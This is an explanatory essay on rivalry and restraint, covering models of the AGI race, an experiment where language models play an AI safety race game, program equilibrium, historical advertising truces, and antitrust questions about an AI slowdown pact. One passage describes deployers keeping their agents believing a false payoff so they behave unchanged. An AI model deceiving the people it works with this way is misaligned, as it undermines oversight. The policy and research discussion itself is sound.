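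A tax equal to the harm, 0.5 per unit, would be too low. Each side would still make an effort of about 42, because it ignores both its harm to the public and what it takes from its rival.

The rivals don't gain from the tax itself, since each still pays 25. If the government returned 22.5 to each, each would be left with 47.5 instead of 25 and might campaign for the tax. But the refund has to be a fixed sum. If each side got back half of the total tax the two paid, it would recover half of its own tax, and the tax would deter it only half as much.

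The main difficulty with a tax is deciding what to count. A government can count messages or bids, but a firm that pays per message might make each one longer or more manipulative. The tax would also fall on messages that tell people something useful.

### Companies racing to build AGI

AI developers also compete with each other to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

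Dziuda explains in an account of the research published by the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. A firm that drops out therefore avoids little of the danger and gives up its chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly describes developers who skimp on safety testing (sometimes called an "alignment tax") because they fear a rival will beat them.

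Whether one firm helps by slowing down alone depends on how its rivals respond. In the Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead the others to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. UChicago Harris adds that this could explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A common rule would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

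Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much smaller benefit. In his model, three companies each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power.

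| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One almost stops, two respond | 57% |
| All three almost stop | 6% |

A company acting alone therefore achieves 27% of what a common rule would. Small cuts may even backfire. Gan finds that rivals respond by speeding up if the winner's prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by slowing down if it is large.

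The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between one company and all three is more informative than any of the percentages.

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits in the Accord on Super Intelligence, made at the White House on 29 September 2026. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further if the companies didn't respond to safer conditions by racing faster.

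#### Danger that the rivals share

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies could keep to a safe pace without any government involvement. In the paper's model, safety research advances at a steady rate. If either company's AI gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can agree to advance only as fast as safety research does, and to race for ever if either breaks the agreement.

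When the risk isn't too high, this agreement can last only if each company gains more from safe progress than from a race in which both take part. Higher risk makes the agreement easier to sustain because it makes that race less attractive. When the risk is very high, a company would slow down even if it expected its rival to keep racing.

Secrecy makes agreement harder, as in the Tullock contest. A company may have a model in its laboratory long before its rivals see it. For a numerical example, suppose each company discounts future profit at 30% a year. Developing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, while safety advances half as fast as AI can. Also suppose that the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the longest delay in discovering a breach at which the agreement still holds:

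| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | No agreement holds |
| 6% | about 10 months |
| 7.5% | about 2.7 years |
| 9% | about 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Harm matters to this condition only because a disaster would destroy the companies' own profits, so a disaster that ruined other people but left the companies in business would not hold them back. The companies also have to agree about the risk. If one estimates it at 9% and the other at 4%, the second would expect to gain by racing.

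### People and language models in a simulated race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play an AI race game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had already tested on people. In each round, two companies choose at the same time to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moves a company forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moves it 1.5 steps and earns more that round whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, the race has a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

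The company in front wins 100, or they split it if they are level. But a winner that took risks may lose everything it has earned. The chance of that is a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose unsafely. These rules give the following average earnings for companies that make the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
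|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, a company with a safe rival would lose by being unsafe in every round, but it needs only one unsafe round to get ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a company that was unsafe once would earn 99 on average, compared with 59 if it always stayed safe. Restraint therefore depends on the rival having time to respond and on nobody knowing which round will be the last.

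The people in Domingos and Han's experiment showed no clear difference in behavior between 60% and 90% risk. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers linked a player's unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If that pattern is real, how a race starts may matter more than how large the danger is.

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found no common strategy. Two models could make unsafe choices about equally often but respond quite differently to risk and to their rival's moves. Adding a third, fourth or fifth company had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated what they stood to earn. Some also played differently when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or changed the labels on the choices.

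These findings are exploratory, and the race is far simpler than a real one. Still, an agreement that relies on retaliation needs agents that can keep track of who did what, and deployers can't tell whether a model can do this from its overall rate of safe choices.

### Commitments that software can make

Rivals may all want an agreement but still fight over which one. Suppose A has 60% of the customers and wants to freeze each side's advertising at its current level, while B wants equal limits. Each would rather accept the other's plan than fight, but may still hold out for its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this to two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

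If one rival can credibly commit to a plan first, the other does best to go along with it. If both commit to different plans at the same time, they fail to coordinate. When the choice comes up repeatedly, each may also reject the other's plan now to improve its chances of getting its own plan later.

More intelligent agents would not necessarily solve this, because separately trained systems may use different standards of fairness. People's standards also differ in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students typically offered 42–48% of the money, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers could find it easier to agree early, before they know which terms would favour them.

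#### Programs that read each other

Software can make some commitments that people can't. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium, in which each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other side's program. In the payoff table from the first section, A and B each get 5 if both hold back and 3 if both escalate. Suppose A submits a program that holds back if B's program is identical to it and escalates otherwise.

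If B submits the same program as A, both hold back and get 5. If B submits anything else, A's program escalates and B gets at most 3. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so they avoid the prisoner's dilemma in a single meeting, without threatening future retaliation.

This version is fragile, because one extra space in B's program would lead to escalation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one in 2019. It holds back with some small probability, and the rest of the time it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always hold back, even if their code differs. Against a program that always escalates, it would usually escalate too.

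In either version, A needs proof that the code it reads is the code B will run. Firms keep their systems secret and update them often, so they would probably need an outside auditor or special hardware to provide it.

#### Making fights cheaper without changing who wins

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more modest aim in 2021, called a safe Pareto improvement. The deployers change their agents' instructions so that no side can end up worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. They don't have to predict the result or agree on what is fair.

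Suppose two agents can each claim a group of customers worth 10 or leave it to the other. If only one claims it, that agent gets 10. If neither does, they share it. If both do, they flood the customers with messages at a cost of 8 to each agent, and each wins half the time, for an average payoff of −3.

The deployers agree that when both agents make a claim, a coin toss will replace the flood of messages. The toss is worth 5 to each deployer on average, but they tell their agents to keep treating a double claim as if it were worth −3, so the agents make the same claims as before. Whenever both would have sent the messages, each deployer is now 8 better off. Customers also avoid the messages, even though the deployers didn't need to consider customers' interests.

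The agents have to keep believing that a clash has a payoff of −3. If A's agent learned that the payoff is now 0, it would claim the customers every time. Each deployer therefore has to be able to check the other's instructions, as with programs that read each other's code.

### What happened when rivals did hold back

For much of the 20th century, American doctors and lawyers agreed, through their professional bodies, not to advertise. They were well placed to keep this agreement because their careers were long and a colleague's advertisement was easy to see. The professional bodies could also discipline anyone who advertised, so nobody had to start advertising in retaliation.

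Agreements to restrict advertising did not necessarily benefit the public, because they restrained the useful part of advertising along with the wasteful part. In 1972, the economist Lee Benham reported that eyeglasses cost substantially more in American states that restricted advertising for them than in states that didn't. In 1977, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on lawyers' price advertising, partly because people need to know what a lawyer will charge.

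#### Cigarettes on television

American law has banned cigarette advertising on television and radio since January 1971. The tobacco companies had offered in 1969 to stop these ads voluntarily, but asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. Because the ban applied to all of them, no company had to trust its rivals to stop advertising.

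According to the Federal Trade Commission, the companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. By 1975 it had risen to $491 million, about the same as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation, because the companies had moved their money into print, billboards and promotions. A limit on one kind of effort saves rivals less if they can compete in other ways.

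Studies by Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin (1988) and Woodrow Eckard (1991) suggest that the ban benefited the companies' shareholders. It also made it harder for new brands to challenge established ones. The shareholders' gain fits the theory that rivals' advertising largely cancels out, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the ban protected the companies from newcomers.

Broadcasters had been required to carry anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements, so when the ban removed the advertisements, most of the messages disappeared too. Contrary to campaigners' hopes, cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly over the next two years. Many other things influence smoking, so the rise doesn't show that the ban increased it, but a truce between sellers can also silence their critics.

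#### Promises about AI in elections

In April 2024, European political parties signed a code of conduct for that year's European Parliament elections. They promised to label the AI-generated content they used and not to spread deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. The research group AI Forensics then found dozens of unlabeled AI-generated images from political parties in the French campaign, mostly from the far right.

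The code had several of the weaknesses described in the theory. Europe-wide parties signed it, but national parties did most of the campaigning. It had no penalties, and a breach could go unnoticed until after the vote, when it was too late to retaliate. Public images are the easiest kind of content to check, so we can learn little from this evidence about private messages or chatbots.

Most of the large German parties made a similar agreement for the federal election of February 2025. They promised to campaign fairly, to label AI content and not to use deepfakes that show opponents saying things they never said. The far-right AfD, which used AI images heavily, was not part of the agreement. If the signatories used fewer AI images than the AfD, that alone would not show that the agreement worked, because their supporters may have liked such images less.

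Two parties that label every image can still publish as many as they like, so labelling may reduce the deception without reducing the effort each party puts in.

### Rivals outside the agreement

As the AfD's absence suggests, rivals can agree to compete less but not to stop completely. In a Tullock contest, if everyone who signed the agreement stopped, anyone who hadn't signed would win the prize.

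Suppose three equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 at *r* = 1. If all three fight, each expects about 11. If two of them agree to act as one, they make a combined effort of 25 and expect 12.5 each, while the outsider expects 25. The agreement helps the outsider much more than its members, so each rival would prefer to stay out while the other two agree.

With more rivals, a small agreement hurts its own members. If *k* out of *n* rivals act as one, each member expects *V*/(*k*(*n* − *k* + 1)²), compared with *V*/*n*² if all of them compete separately. Members gain only if at least four rivals join in a group of five, or at least eight in a group of ten. The public may gain from a smaller agreement because total effort still falls, but the rivals would have no reason to make one.

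The automation example has the same threshold. When one of the five firms automates a job, every firm loses 10 in sales. If four firms hold back and the fifth doesn't, the four lose 10 each and the fifth gains 20. The four are still better off than if everyone automated, when they would each lose 20, but each would rather be the one that automates.

For AI developers, the most important outsiders may be abroad. Gan considers ending the race another way, by having every company publish its findings at once so that nobody can get ahead. In his model, this slows the companies as much as a common rule would. But he notes that foreign rivals could read the findings too, which his model leaves out.

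### The risk of breaking antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to slow down can also look like a cartel. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

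Amodei wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman replied two days later that his company would not wait for one. The next day, an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to end the agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

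The complaint relies almost entirely on what executives said publicly, and it doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Public promises make it easier for rivals to trust each other and for outsiders to check on them, but they also supply the evidence for a lawsuit.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

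Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several thought existing law was enough to distinguish a genuine safety standard from an agreement to suppress competition. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. But many would welcome guidance from the authorities, such as a prompt official opinion on a specific plan before companies carry it out.

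One expert doubted that the authorities should weigh safety against lost competition, because they lack the expertise to judge safety and a Supreme Court decision arguably forbids it. On that view, an agreement to limit speed would be hard to defend however dangerous the race was. Gan suggests treating agreements about the pace of research and safety standards differently from agreements about prices or output, though he doesn't claim that exempting them would be harmless.

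A law that limits every company avoids most of this risk, because the companies then obey a rule instead of making an agreement. The tobacco companies got their truce that way. A law also binds domestic rivals that would have refused to sign an agreement, but the government has to decide for itself which kinds of competition are worth stopping.
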